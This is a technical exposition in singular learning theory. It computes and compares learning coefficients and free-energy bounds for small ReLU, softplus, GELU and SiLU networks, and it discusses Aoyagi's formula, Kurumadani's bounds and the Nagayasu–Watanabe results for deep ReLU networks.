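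### Aoyagi's theorem for ReLU networks

A published formula appears to cover this network. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) derives learning coefficients for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units from exact values for linear networks. The derivation divides the input space into regions, one for each set of hidden units that can be active together. Aoyagi first removes any unit that stays at zero on all inputs near the true parameter. For example, if x₁, x₂ ≥ 0, the unit relu(−x₁ − x₂ − 1) is removed because it is zero on every input.

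The loss is then a sum of integrals over the regions with positive volume, and inside each region the network is a linear function of its input. For a fixed region, the mean square of a polynomial in x lies between two positive multiples of the sum of its squared coefficients. The multipliers come from the smallest and largest eigenvalues of a matrix of input moments over the region. Aoyagi therefore replaces the loss with the squared errors in slopes and offsets, which depend on products of weights as in a linear network.

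Finally, Aoyagi sorts the hidden units into groups. Each group contributes the coefficient of a linear network with one extra input for the bias, and the contributions add because the groups have separate parameters. Take a group with p outputs and q inputs, counting the bias, whose true linear map has rank r. If r equals the size of the group's smallest layer, its contribution is

r(p + q − r)/2

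At a merged point both units are active on the same inputs, x > 0, so they form one group with p = 1, q = 2 and r = 1. The formula then gives λ = 1, but the direct calculation gives 4/3.

The missing 1/3 comes from the interval between the kinks. This interval has length zero at the true parameter, so the sum over regions of positive volume leaves it out. Aoyagi's argument has no consistent way to include it, because the comparison holds for a fixed region and this interval moves with the parameters. Between the left kink and zero, the true output is zero and the network's output is a₁(x − b₁). At the merged point with equal weights, the slope a₁ is 1/2, so the squared coefficients do not vanish. The loss vanishes there only because the interval shrinks to length zero, and both eigenvalues in the comparison shrink to zero with it.

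Leaving out part of a loss can only enlarge the set of parameters below a given level. At merged points the formula therefore gives a lower bound on λ. It agrees with direct calculation elsewhere on the optimal set:

| Parameter that reproduces relu(x) | Direct calculation | Aoyagi's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinks at 0, a₁ and a₂ positive | 4/3 | 1 |
| a₂ = 0, kink b₂ inside (−1, 1) but not at 0 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
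| Second unit dead, b₂ > 1 | 1 | 1 |

A small region also opens in the last two rows when b₁ moves away from zero, but its contribution is of order |b₁|³, which is smaller than the quadratic term from moving b₁. At a merged point, the quadratic terms from the two moving kinks can cancel, leaving only the cubic term. Because the last row has the smallest coefficient, checking the global λ under a prior that allows dead units would not reveal the discrepancy.

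The 4/3 comes from the elementary integrals above, not from a published correction. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) lists the ReLU coefficient among Aoyagi's results and cites it as a preprint. In October 2026, *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* still cited only the preprint. A month later, *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* named ReLU networks as a direction for future work.

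### Why the standard form fails

The volume calculation settles only the geometric half of the theory. The statistical half needs Watanabe's standard form, in which the log likelihood ratio f, divided by the square root of K, extends continuously to the optimal set after a change of coordinates. For Gaussian noise Z and an error δ(x) in the output,

f = −Zδ(x) + δ(x)²/2

so the shape of δ decides whether the quotient has a limit. Take a₁ = a₂ = 1/2 and kinks at ±t with t > 0. Dividing the triangle by its root mean square gives

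e_t(x) = √(3/t) (1 − |x|/t) for |x| < t

and zero for all other x. As t shrinks, the bump becomes narrower and taller. At every x other than zero it tends to zero, yet its root mean square stays at one. A limit in L² would have to be zero almost everywhere and have norm one, so no limit exists.

In the regular example with an unknown two-dimensional mean, the quotient had a limit along every ray, so a coordinate for the direction was enough to repair it. Here there is a line along which the quotient has no limit, so no change of coordinates can help. Resolution maps are proper, so only a bounded part of the new space lies over a bounded set of parameters, and the points corresponding to t must accumulate somewhere as t goes to zero. If the standard form held there, some sequence of bumps would converge in L², up to sign, but no such sequence converges.

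A smooth activation σ avoids the problem. If two units move apart by equal amounts, their combined output changes by approximately t²σ″(x)/2. Divided by its norm, this change tends to a multiple of σ″, an ordinary function. *Asymptotics for regression models under loss of identifiability* (Rynkiewicz, 2013) uses an expansion with such second-derivative terms to control the fluctuations. For ReLU, the second derivative is a delta function, which lies outside L², and the triangle is that delta function spread over a width of 2t.

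The bumps at different scales are also nearly unrelated. For t < t′ and r = t/t′, the correlation between e_t and e_t′ is

½ √r (3 − r)

which is of order (t/t′)^(1/2). Scales that differ by a factor of 4 have correlation 0.69, and a factor of 100 reduces it to 0.15. Because the correlation depends only on the ratio, the noise in the limit of many data points behaves like a stationary random process in log t. It keeps fluctuating as t goes to zero and never settles on a value.

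Watanabe (2010) remarks in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* that in ordinary learning problems a realizable truth satisfies all of the theory's assumptions. The merged pair is an exception because f is not an analytic function of the parameters with values in L², even though the truth is realizable and has relatively finite variance.

### The effect on maximum likelihood

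The unlimited number of nearly independent bumps has long been a problem for the theory of best-fitting parameters. A two-unit ReLU network with one real input is a form of segmented regression, which fits a broken line whose break points are unknown. *The Log Likelihood Ratio in Segmented Regression* (Feder, 1975) showed by example that when the truth has fewer segments than the model, the estimates are not asymptotically normal and the log likelihood ratio does not follow its usual chi-square distribution.

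*Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* (Fukumizu, 2003) gives a general condition under which the best fit's advantage over the truth grows without bound. Each path leaving the truth has a score function, which is the rate at which the log likelihood changes along the path. The condition is that, after each score function is scaled to norm one, some sequence of them from different paths tends to zero in probability. The proof picks many nearly uncorrelated scores from the sequence and uses the fact that the largest of k independent standard normal variables is about √(2 log k). Fukumizu applies the condition to tanh networks.

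It also applies to the ReLU pair. If the first unit is held at the truth and the second has a small positive weight a₂ and a kink at c, the score is proportional to Z·relu(x − c). As c approaches 1, the score's support shrinks toward the edge of the input range, so the score normalized to norm one tends to zero in probability. A prior that keeps kinks away from the edge doesn't remove the problem, because a path with small a₂ and nearly merged kinks gives narrow bumps near zero. The loss is less smooth along that path, but Fukumizu allows weaker conditions for asymptotic normality.

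This contradicts *Asymptotic statistics for multilayer perceptron with ReLu hidden units* (Rynkiewicz, 2018), which concludes that the degree of overfitting stays bounded in probability for ReLU networks with surplus units. The proof requires the normalised errors to form a Donsker class, a set of functions over which the central limit theorem holds uniformly. Such a set cannot contain infinitely many functions that are all at least some fixed distance apart, but the bumps at t = 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on are such functions. The proof has a gap where it expands the error linearly. When the weights are equal and the kinks are at ±t, every linear term is zero, so the entire error is in the remainder, which the paper treats as negligible.

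### The bounded term in the free energy

Bayesian learning averages over parameters, so the rare parameters that fit the noise best matter less. Near a merged point with both weights well above zero, the important values of t have nK of order one, so t is of order n^(−1/3), while u and s are of order n^(−1/2). At n = 10,000 and equal weights, nK reaches one at t = 0.13. The interval between the kinks then contains about 1,340 data points, enough for the central limit theorem to approximate the noise in the bump well.

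In the rescaled variable n^(1/3)t, the Gaussian approximation to the noise has the same distribution at every n, because correlations depend only on ratios. Its correlation with the noise in u and s is of order √t and disappears in the limit. For equal weights, the exponent in the free energy integral therefore splits into an ordinary Gaussian part in u and s, and a separate part

−nK + √(2nK) ξ(t)

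where K = |t|³/24 and ξ(t) is the stationary process. The random factor is of order one. This calculation suggests that

F_n = nS_n + (4/3) log n + O_p(1)

under a prior that excludes dead units, with a bounded term that converges in law. Under the standard assumptions such convergence is a theorem, which Watanabe restates in the 2012 paper and credits to earlier work, but there the limit comes from a random function defined on the whole resolved space, including the points over the optimal set. Here the process ξ has no value at t = 0, and the limit comes from rescaling around that point.

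Half of the formula, the upper bound on F_n, has a short proof that doesn't use the standard form. We restrict the free energy integral to parameters with K ≤ 1/n, which have prior probability v(1/n). By Jensen's inequality, F_n − nS_n is at most −log v(1/n) plus the average of nK_n over those parameters. That average has mean at most one, and the relatively finite variance condition bounds its variance. The upper bound therefore holds with 4/3 as the coefficient of log n.

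The matching lower bound is easy for learners who raise the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1. Averaged over the Gaussian noise, one data point's likelihood ratio p/p₀ raised to the power β equals

exp(−β(1 − β)δ(x)²/2)

For bounded weights, multiplying over n data points and averaging over the inputs gives at most exp(−cnK) for some positive constant c. The integral over the prior is then at most a constant times n^(−4/3) on average, and Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with high probability. At β = 1, which is ordinary Bayesian learning, the exponent is zero, so the argument gives no useful bound. A proof for this case needs uniform control of the noise over all scales and all splits of the slope, including splits with a₂ near zero, where the maximum likelihood diverges.

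That divergence probably does not change the formula. Near a₂ = 0, the prior volume with K ≤ 1/n shrinks by a factor of about √2 each time the distance between the kinks doubles. Most of the integral therefore comes from distances of order n^(−1/3) and weights well above zero, where the noise remains of order one. This scaling argument does not prove the lower bound at β = 1.

The prediction theorem is also unproved for this network. Taking expectations in the upper bound on free energy shows that the expected generalization errors E[G_k], summed over sample sizes k up to n, total at most (4/3) log n plus a constant. If nE[G_n] converges, its limit is therefore at most 4/3. Proving that it converges to 4/3 would require control of the posterior from one sample size to the next, which Watanabe obtains from the standard form.

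## The same network with softplus, GELU or SiLU

Softplus, GELU and SiLU are real analytic functions that look like ReLU with a rounded corner. Softplus is log(1 + eˣ). GELU is xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. SiLU, also known as Swish, is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Replacing x by kx and dividing the output by k sharpens the corner, and each function tends to relu(x) as the sharpness k grows. If the inputs and weights are bounded and the truth is realizable, a network of these units meets Watanabe's assumptions at every finite k.

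### The argument from smooth approximation

People often cite this convergence as a reason not to worry about ReLU. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland (2023) lists the fact that ReLU networks are not analytic among the objections to singular learning theory that he considers weak, and says only that it "seems unimportant". On activations such as Swish, he points to universal approximation theorems, many of which hold regardless of the details of the activation.

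Carroll gave a more detailed version of the argument when a reader of his post on the symmetries of two-layer ReLU networks asked how much depended on the ReLU. He answered that the exact symmetries do, and that a Swish network has a very different optimal set. But if the Swish is so sharp that it is numerically indistinguishable from a ReLU, the two losses nearly coincide, and he expected the posteriors and the training dynamics to be practically identical. As far as he knew, little work had been done on how the posterior changes as the sharpness falls.

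Two critical posts also treat exact assumptions loosely. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* treats analyticity as essentially a smoothness assumption. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* compares singular models to the symmetric models of condensed-matter physics, where physicists first discovered phenomena that also occur without exact symmetry.

Nagayasu and Watanabe, by contrast, hold that the analytic methods cannot be applied to a ReLU network, so they bound its free energy directly. A commenter under Hoogland's post had a more practical objection. GELU is a more complicated function than ReLU, which probably makes the learning coefficient harder to compute, and using a sequence of smooth approximations adds further complications. ReLU also has the rescaling symmetry, and the commenter thought it might be a mistake to give up a symmetry in a theory that benefits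 from them.

The two-unit network is small enough to test both positions.

### Two smooth units fitting one

Let σ be softplus, GELU or SiLU at a fixed sharpness. The network's output is a₁σ(x − b₁) + a₂σ(x − b₂), and x is uniform on [−1, 1] as before. The true output is now σ(x), so the truth is still realizable. The coordinates u = a₁ + a₂ − 1, s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and t = (b₂ − b₁)/2 are the same as for ReLU.

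Near a merged point with a₁ and a₂ positive, a Taylor expansion in b₁ and b₂ gives the error

uσ(x) − sσ′(x) + ½(a₁b₁² + a₂b₂²)σ″(x) + ⋯

When u = s = 0, the bracket equals 4a₁a₂t². The remaining terms are of third order in the displacements, so they are small compared with the ones shown. On [−1, 1] the functions σ, σ′ and σ″ are linearly independent, which means that no combination of them vanishes unless all its coefficients do. The mean square of the error therefore lies between two positive multiples of the sum of the squared coefficients, and K lies between two positive multiples of

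u² + s² + t⁴

The same integration as for ReLU gives a volume of (8π/5)ε^(5/4), so λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4 and m = 1. The ReLU pair has |t|³ instead of t⁴, so its λ is 4/3.

The rest of the optimal set does not lower this value. Where a₂ = 0 and b₂ ≠ 0, the local coefficient is 3/2, as for ReLU, and where both are zero it is again 5/4.

Watanabe's theorems apply here as stated. The free energy is nS_n + (5/4) log n + O_p(1), and the expected generalization error is 5/(4n) plus a smaller remainder. The corresponding formulas for the ReLU pair remain unproved.

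### Where the two losses separate

The value is 5/4 at every finite sharpness k, but 4/3 for the limiting ReLU network. The two values are consistent because of the constant in front of t⁴.

Take a₁ = a₂ = 1/2 with the kinks at ±t, and let σ be softplus of sharpness k, log(1 + e^(kx))/k. For small t the error is approximately ½t²σ″(x), so

K ≈ t⁴E[σ″(X)²]/8

The first derivative of σ is the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), and the second is kp(1 − p). Because dp = kp(1 − p)dx, the integral of σ″² over the line is k times the integral of p(1 − p) from 0 to 1, which is k/6. If k is large, almost all of this integral comes from inputs within a few multiples of 1/k of zero. With input density 1/2, this gives

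K ≈ kt⁴/96

The ReLU pair has K = t³/24 for t > 0, which equals the quartic expression at t = 4/k. When the kinks are much farther apart than 4/k, rounding the corners hardly changes the ReLU network's triangular error, so K is close to the cubic. When they are much closer together, the rounded corners overlap and K is close to the quartic. At t = 4/k, numerical integration gives a K of about 70 percent of the value both expressions give.

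The posterior concentrates where nK is of order one. At the crossover K is about 1.9/k³, so n is about k³/2. This is about 500 data points for k = 10, with kinks at ±0.4, and about 500,000 for k = 100, with kinks at ±0.04. With much less data, the softplus pair has the free energy of a ReLU pair, with a penalty that grows like (4/3) log n, and with much more data the growth slows to (5/4) log n.

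The same calculation works for GELU and SiLU. For SiLU, it requires the second derivative of Swish with a given sharpness. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the formula. Unlike softplus, GELU and SiLU have second derivatives that change sign, but the squares of these derivatives still integrate to a multiple of k.

| Activation of sharpness k | Largest distance from ReLU | K for small t | Crossover |
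|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.69/k | kt⁴/96 | t ≈ 4/k |
| SiLU | 0.28/k | kt⁴/36 | t ≈ 1.5/k |
| GELU | 0.17/k | kt⁴/21 | t ≈ 0.9/k |

The scale k³ also follows from a more general argument. A softplus unit and a ReLU unit differ appreciably only on inputs within about 1/k of the kink, where the difference is of order 1/k. Their root mean square difference is therefore of order k^(−3/2) (more exactly, 0.55k^(−3/2)). At the same parameters, the errors of the two networks then differ in root mean square by at most a constant times k^(−3/2). For ε well above k^(−3), the two volume functions therefore agree up to a constant factor. Below that level the comparison gives no information, so it cannot determine λ, which is defined by the limit ε → 0.

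Carroll's argument about the posterior therefore holds. A Swish that differs from ReLU by at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the relative precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, has a sharpness k of about 2.3 million. Reaching the crossover would then take more than 10¹⁹ data points, so no data set will distinguish the two posteriors. His remark about training dynamics needs a separate argument, because gradients depend on σ′, and near the kink σ′ differs from the ReLU's slope by about 1/2 however large k is.

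Even past the crossover, the difference between 4/3 and 5/4 has little effect until n is much larger. It changes the penalty by one twelfth of log n, so a further millionfold increase in data widens the gap between the two free energies by only about 1.2.

Practitioners, though, use GELU and SiLU at sharpness one, so the effective sharpness depends on the size of a unit's incoming weight. Since log(1 + e^(cx)) is c times a softplus of sharpness c, an incoming weight of 3 on inputs between −1 and 1 gives an effective sharpness of 3, and k³ is 27. At such weights, any realistic data set is past the crossover. The GELU network is then an analytic model in its own right, and its learning coefficient is a poor guide to that of the ReLU network with the same architecture.

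### Approximation bounds the coefficient from neither side

The smooth networks might still give a bound on the ReLU value, because in many families a small perturbation makes a singularity milder. For example, the function w⁴ + δw² has λ = 1/2 for every δ > 0 but λ = 1/4 at δ = 0. By a general theorem in complex geometry, if analytic functions converge uniformly on a fixed complex neighbourhood, the threshold of the limit is at most the limit of the thresholds.

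The merged pair changes in the opposite direction, from 5/4 up to 4/3. The theorem does not apply, because softplus is not analytic on one fixed complex neighbourhood for every sharpness k. It is singular wherever e^(kx) = −1, and the singular points nearest zero are x = ±iπ/k. As k grows, these points approach the real line, so the power series around zero converges on an ever shorter interval.

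In other versions of the same network, the coefficient falls in the limit instead of rising. If the prior allows kinks b₂ beyond 1, the ReLU network can switch its second unit off completely, and its global coefficient is 1. The smooth units are analytic, so they cannot be zero on all the inputs. The softplus network's coefficient is 5/4 for every k and drops to 1 in the limit.

In practice a smooth unit can be very nearly dead. With k = 10, b₂ = 2 and a₂ = 1, the surplus softplus unit raises K by e⁻²⁰/8000, or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, so nK doesn't reach one until n is almost four trillion. Up to then the posterior is almost the same as if the unit were dead, and the ReLU value of 1 describes the free energy much better than the exact 5/4. The sample size at which this changes grows exponentially in k for dead units, compared with k³ for merged kinks.

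The rescaling symmetry gives the largest gap, which supports the commenter's objection. So far the incoming weights have been fixed at one, which loses generality for a smooth unit but not for ReLU. If the two incoming weights c₁ and c₂ instead vary between 1/2 and 2, the network has six parameters. With dead units excluded, the ReLU network still has λ = 4/3.

In the smooth network, near a merged point with positive outgoing weights, K grows quadratically in three combinations of the parameters: the total outgoing weight, the average shift and the average incoming weight. The two units can still differ from each other in shift and in incoming weight, and K grows like the fourth power of each of these differences. The coefficient is therefore

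3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 2

A regular model with six parameters would have λ = 3. Smoothing the corner raises λ from 4/3 to 2, but lowers it from 4/3 to 5/4 when the incoming weights are fixed.

The broken rescaling symmetry becomes detectable at the same scale as before. Doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight turns a softplus of sharpness k into one of sharpness 2k. For a single unit with outgoing weight one, this gives an excess loss of about 0.07/k³. With far fewer than k³ data points, the posterior spreads along the rescaling direction as if the symmetry were exact. Beyond that point, the penalty grows by an extra (2/3) log n, or about 4.6 for each thousandfold increase in data. This is eight times the effect of changing t³ to t⁴.

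### Upper bounds for wider networks

No general formula gives λ exactly for larger networks with analytic activations, but Kurumadani derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer. These bounds depend on the activation through its Taylor series at zero, in particular on which powers of x have nonzero coefficients.

The simplest case has one input, one output and no biases. Suppose the truth needs one unit and the network has R surplus units with incoming weights b_i and outgoing weights a_i. If the surplus incoming weights are close to zero, those units together contribute

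Σ a_iσ(b_i x) = Σ c_s x^s (a₁b₁^s + ⋯ + a_R b_R^s)

where the sum on the right runs over the orders s at which the Taylor coefficient c_s is nonzero. Now let all the b_i have size about ε^τ, for some τ > 0. This restricts the prior volume by a factor ε^(Rτ). At order s, the bracket is then ε^(sτ) times a combination of the outgoing weights. For K to be at most ε, the bracket must be at most about √ε, which costs a further factor ε^(1/2 − sτ) if sτ is below 1/2 and nothing otherwise. Adding the exponents and choosing the best τ gives an upper bound on λ, because the set under consideration is only part of the region where K ≤ ε.

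Kurumadani obtains the bound by explicit changes of coordinates and describes the result as a shopping rule. A shop sells one item for each order s, at price s. A buyer with a budget of R buys at most R items, cheapest first, and may buy a fraction of the last one. Each item bought adds 1/2 to the bound on λ, as does each of the two parameters of the true unit. Higher prices mean fewer items and therefore a smaller coefficient, which is good for learning.

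The prices depend on the activation:

- tanh has only odd powers, so its prices are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.
- GELU and SiLU have prices 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on.
- eˣ − 1 has every power, so its prices are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on.

The SiLU list follows from a formula in *Higher-Order Transformer Derivative Estimates for Explicit Pathwise Learning Guarantees* (2024). The s-th derivative of SiLU is s times the (s − 1)-th derivative of the logistic function, plus a term with a factor of x, which is zero at x = 0. The logistic function minus 1/2 is odd, so the logistic function's derivatives of positive even order are also zero at x = 0. The s-th derivative of SiLU at zero is therefore nonzero only when s is 1 or even.

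Softplus equals log 2 at zero, so it falls outside Kurumadani's assumption that σ(0) = 0. Its Taylor series at zero has nonzero coefficients at orders 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The volume argument still works. Order zero adds nothing to the limited total, so the selection always includes it, and the full limit remains for the other R − 1 orders.

The surplus units can also merge with the true unit instead of switching off. We then expand around the true unit's incoming weight. The first-order term drops out because moving the true unit has the same effect, leaving orders 2, 3, 4 and so on for every activation, including softplus. With one surplus unit, the order-2 term adds 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4, so the bound is 1 + 1/4 = 5/4, in agreement with the calculation for kinks. For the ReLU pair, the size of the error grows like t^(3/2), so the order is 3/2. This adds 1/(2 × 3/2) = 1/3 and gives 1 + 1/3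 = 4/3.

| Surplus units | GELU, SiLU, switched off | Softplus, switched off | tanh, switched off | Merged, any of these | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 3.25 | 2.57 | 2.60 | 11 |
| 100 | 6.23 | 6.73 | 6.00 | 7.36 | 101 |

As the number of surplus units grows, the configuration that gives the lower bound changes from the merged one to the switched-off one. According to Kurumadani, this happens after 17 surplus units for GELU and SiLU with one input and up to three outputs. For tanh with one output, it happens after 9.

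For tanh with one input, the smaller of the two bounds equals the exact learning coefficient, which earlier work had determined. For GELU and SiLU, the table gives only upper bounds, except in the first row, where direct calculation confirms the value 5/4. With two or more inputs, the method's bound can be larger than the exact coefficient. In Kurumadani's example, a network with the identity as its activation, this happens in one of the four known cases.

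How fast these bounds grow with width depends on how densely the nonzero orders are spaced. For tanh, GELU and SiLU, the orders eventually rise in steps of two, so about √R of them fit within a sum of R, and the bound grows like √R/2. For eˣ − 1 the orders rise in steps of one, and the bound grows faster by a factor of √2. GELU and tanh have quite different Taylor series, but the difference between their bounds stays bounded as the network gets wider.

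Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, extends the volume argument to wide tanh networks with many inputs and outputs, for a true output of zero. With M inputs, N outputs and H hidden units, where H is much larger than M and N, λ is at most a constant that depends on M times

H^(M/(M+1)) N^(1/(M+1))

For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the bound is about 13,700, while half the number of parameters is one million. The bound requires an odd activation function whose odd Taylor coefficients are all nonzero, so it does not apply directly to GELU, SiLU or softplus.

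Watanabe compares this with a network whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so that it learns only the outgoing weights. That model is regular, and its coefficient is HN/2, or 500,000 in the example. Learning the extra million parameters cuts the coefficient by a factor of at least 36. The formula HN/2 requires only that the hidden units compute linearly independent functions, so it also holds for ReLU units if none are dead or duplicates. The activation's smoothness affects λ only when the network also learns its incoming weights.

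When it does learn them, a ReLU network without biases can have a much smaller coefficient than any in the table. Suppose there is one input and the true output is relu(x). If all the incoming weights are positive, the network computes relu(x) times the sum of the products a_i b_i. K then depends only on this sum and grows quadratically as the sum moves away from 1, so λ = 1/2 for any number of surplus units. For the smooth activations, λ is 5/4 with one surplus unit, and for tanh it reaches 6 with a hundred.

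## A deep ReLU network larger than the truth

The calculations so far stop at one hidden layer, and most of them at two units. For deep ReLU networks, Nagayasu and Watanabe prove an upper bound instead of an exact value. In their setting, a "teacher" network generates the data, and a "student" network that is wider and deeper learns from them. The student's expected free energy satisfies

E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU log n + C

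where S is the entropy of the truth (the expected value of S_n) and C does not depend on n. If the inputs are bounded or non-negative, λ_ReLU is half the number of the teacher's parameters, however large the student is.

The input is layer 1, the output is layer N, and layer k has width H_k. A star marks the teacher's values. Each layer multiplies the values below it by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies ReLU, and the observed outputs include standard Gaussian noise. The student has the same input and output widths as the teacher, at least as many layers, and at least as many units in each corresponding hidden layer. Its extra layers are at least as wide as the teacher's last hidden layer. The proof also assumes that the inputs have a finite mean square and that the prior density stays above a positive constant on the region described below.

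### From the random loss to a volume

The free energy, apart from nS_n, is −log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw, and K_n is random. Watanabe's standard form controls this randomness when the model is analytic. An upper bound on the average needs much less. The expression is a concave function of K_n, so by Jensen's inequality its average over data sets is at most its value at the average of K_n, which is K:

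E[F_n] ≤ nS − log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

This step uses no property of ReLU. Haussler and Opper proved the same inequality for very general families of distributions in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* (1996), and published a shorter version as *Mutual information, metric entropy and cumulative relative entropy risk* (1997). They bound the cumulative risk, which is the sum of the expected generalization errors over the first n predictions and equals E[F_n] − nS.

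A lemma of Clarke and Barron from 1990 is simpler still. As *Locally Adaptive Bayesian Isotonic Regression using Half Shrinkage Priors* (2022) quotes it, the average risk over n predictions is at most ε − (1/n) log v(ε) for every ε > 0. Taking ε = 1/n and multiplying by n gives

E[F_n] ≤ nS + 1 − log v(1/n)

Any lower bound on the volume function therefore gives an upper bound on the expected free energy. If v follows the usual power law, the right side contains λ log n − (m−1) log log n, whether or not K is analytic.

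The prior can be irregular too. The isotonic regression paper applies the lemma to the horseshoe prior, whose density rises to infinity at zero. When K = η²/2 and the true η is zero, v(ε) is at least a constant times √ε log(1 + 1/ε). The penalty is then at most ½ log n − log log n plus a constant, as if the multiplicity were 2, even though the loss is quadratic.

Haussler and Opper give an example with a jump in the likelihood. The density is e^(−(y−θ)) for y > θ and zero below θ. If θ lies below the true value, the excess loss equals the distance between them, and if θ lies above it, the excess loss is infinite. The volume of parameters with excess loss below ε is therefore proportional to ε, so λ = 1. Their bounds confirm that the cumulative risk grows like log n, twice as fast as in a smooth family with one parameter.

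### A region where the student copies the teacher

The remaining step is to find a large set of student parameters for which K is at most a constant times 1/n. Nagayasu and Watanabe construct this set by letting most of the student's weights vary over intervals that do not shrink as n grows.

Above the first hidden layer, a surplus unit is dead whenever its bias and incoming weights are negative. Its output is then always zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's function.

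Each surplus layer must pass on the outputs of the teacher's last hidden layer, and it uses H*_(N*−1) units to do so. Their weight matrix is close to the identity, with slightly larger positive entries, and their biases are positive. Since the incoming values are non-negative, each of these units stays on the linear part of its ReLU, so the layer applies an invertible matrix and a shift. The student's output weights undo the product of these matrices and its output bias removes the shifts, so the matrices do not need exact values.

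The remaining weights and biases correspond one to one to the teacher's parameters, and each must lie within 1/√n of its target. To bound the resulting error, the proof uses the fact that ReLU is Lipschitz with constant one:

|relu(s) − relu(t)| ≤ |s − t|

Each layer therefore multiplies an incoming error by at most the norm of its weight matrix. Applying this layer by layer shows that the student's output differs from the teacher's by at most c(‖x‖ + 1)/√n. Squaring this bound and averaging over the inputs gives K ≤ c′/n. If the teacher has d* parameters, the region has prior probability of order n^(−d*/2), which gives λ_ReLU = d*/2.

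The first hidden layer needs separate treatment because its inputs can be negative. If the inputs are non-negative, negative weights and biases switch off the surplus units. If the inputs are bounded, small weights and a sufficiently negative bias do the same. If the inputs are unbounded in every direction, a surplus unit with nonzero incoming weights is active for some inputs. The proof then keeps that unit's outgoing weights to the working units of the next layer within 1/√n of zero, which adds to the penalty. This addition is avoidable for Gaussian inputs, because incoming weights that shrink like 1/√(log n) already make a surplus unit's contribution negligible.

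### The two formulas

For bounded or non-negative inputs, the count is

λ_ReLU = ½ Σ H_k*(H*_(k−1) + 1)

where k runs from 2 to N*. For general inputs, the bound has the additional term

½ H₃*(H₂ − H₂*)

so the width of the student's first hidden layer matters, but its depth and its other widths do not. The paper describes the general formula as half the number of the teacher's parameters, but that description fits only the first formula.

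A teacher with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 5 units and one output has 55 + 30 + 6 = 91 parameters.

| Student's hidden layers | Half the student's parameters | Bound, bounded or non-negative inputs | Bound, general inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 5 units | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 2 layers of 1,000 units | 506,500.5 | 45.5 | 2,533 |
| 6 layers of 1,000 units | 2,508,500.5 | 45.5 | 2,533 |

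The general formula needs a correction when the teacher has one hidden layer and the student has more. In that case, the surplus units of the first hidden layer feed a surplus layer in which H₂* units carry the teacher's values. The construction therefore needs H₂*(H₂ − H₂*) additional small weights, but the printed formula has H₃*(H₂ − H₂*), where H₃* is the number of outputs.

The constant C depends on the size of the student and can be large. If the inputs are non-negative and the prior treats all weights and biases independently and symmetrically about zero, every parameter that must be negative adds log 2 to C. In the largest student in the table, switching off the surplus units requires 40,795 negative signs, which add about 28,000. (The published region also fixes the signs of weights between two surplus units, which the argument does not need.) At a million data points, the term 45.5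 log n is about 629. The resulting bound on the average generalization error over the first million predictions is therefore at least about 0.03. A better choice of region might lower it, but the theorem makes only the coefficient of log n independent of the student's size.

The truth need not be exactly a ReLU network. Nagayasu and Watanabe note that the inequality still holds if the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the network is o(1/n) at some parameter. For a fixed network and a fixed truth that it cannot express, this condition eventually fails as n grows.

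### How far the bound can lie above the true value

The smallest teacher with a hidden unit has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Its four parameters are an incoming weight, a hidden bias, an outgoing weight and an output bias, so the bound on λ is 2. The rescaling symmetry makes one of the four redundant, because near the teacher the function depends only on the slope, the position of the kink and the output bias. K is therefore at most a constant times a sum of three squares, so λ is at most 3/2. In a larger teacher whose hidden units all have some nonzero connection, each hidden unit lowers the bound by 1/2 in the same way. For the teacher in the table, this lowers the bound from 45.5 to 40.5.

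In other cases the bound is exact. The two-unit network from earlier had fixed incoming weights and no output bias, so a one-unit teacher of the same form has only two parameters. The same construction gives a bound of 1, which equals the global coefficient when the prior allows a dead second unit. If the prior excludes dead units, the coefficient is 4/3, which exceeds the bound. This does not contradict the theorem, because such a prior assigns zero probability to the region used in the proof.

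The result does not depend on width because units can be switched off. Watanabe starts from the same Jensen inequality for wide tanh networks without biases, with a true output of zero. A unit in these networks outputs zero on every input only if all its incoming weights are zero. The region used there consists of parameters whose incoming weights are at most n^(−t) in size, and the resulting bound grows with the width. For the same truth, a ReLU network with hidden biases but no output biases can switch off every unit on bounded inputs, so its coefficient is 0 if the prior allows this.

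Watanabe also proves that, for any activation, any truth and every n, learning only the outgoing weights gives an expected free energy at least as large as learning both sets of weights. Here the incoming weights are fixed at random values drawn from the prior, and the expected free energy is averaged over these draws. The proof again needs only Jensen's inequality. The result gives an upper bound for ReLU networks too, but the bound is usually weak because every surplus unit adds to the free energy when the incoming weights are fixed.

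### Convolutional layers and skip connections

How surplus layers are treated depends on the architecture. *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) studies image classifiers with bounded inputs. Their first layers are convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position of the image, and the layers after those are fully connected.

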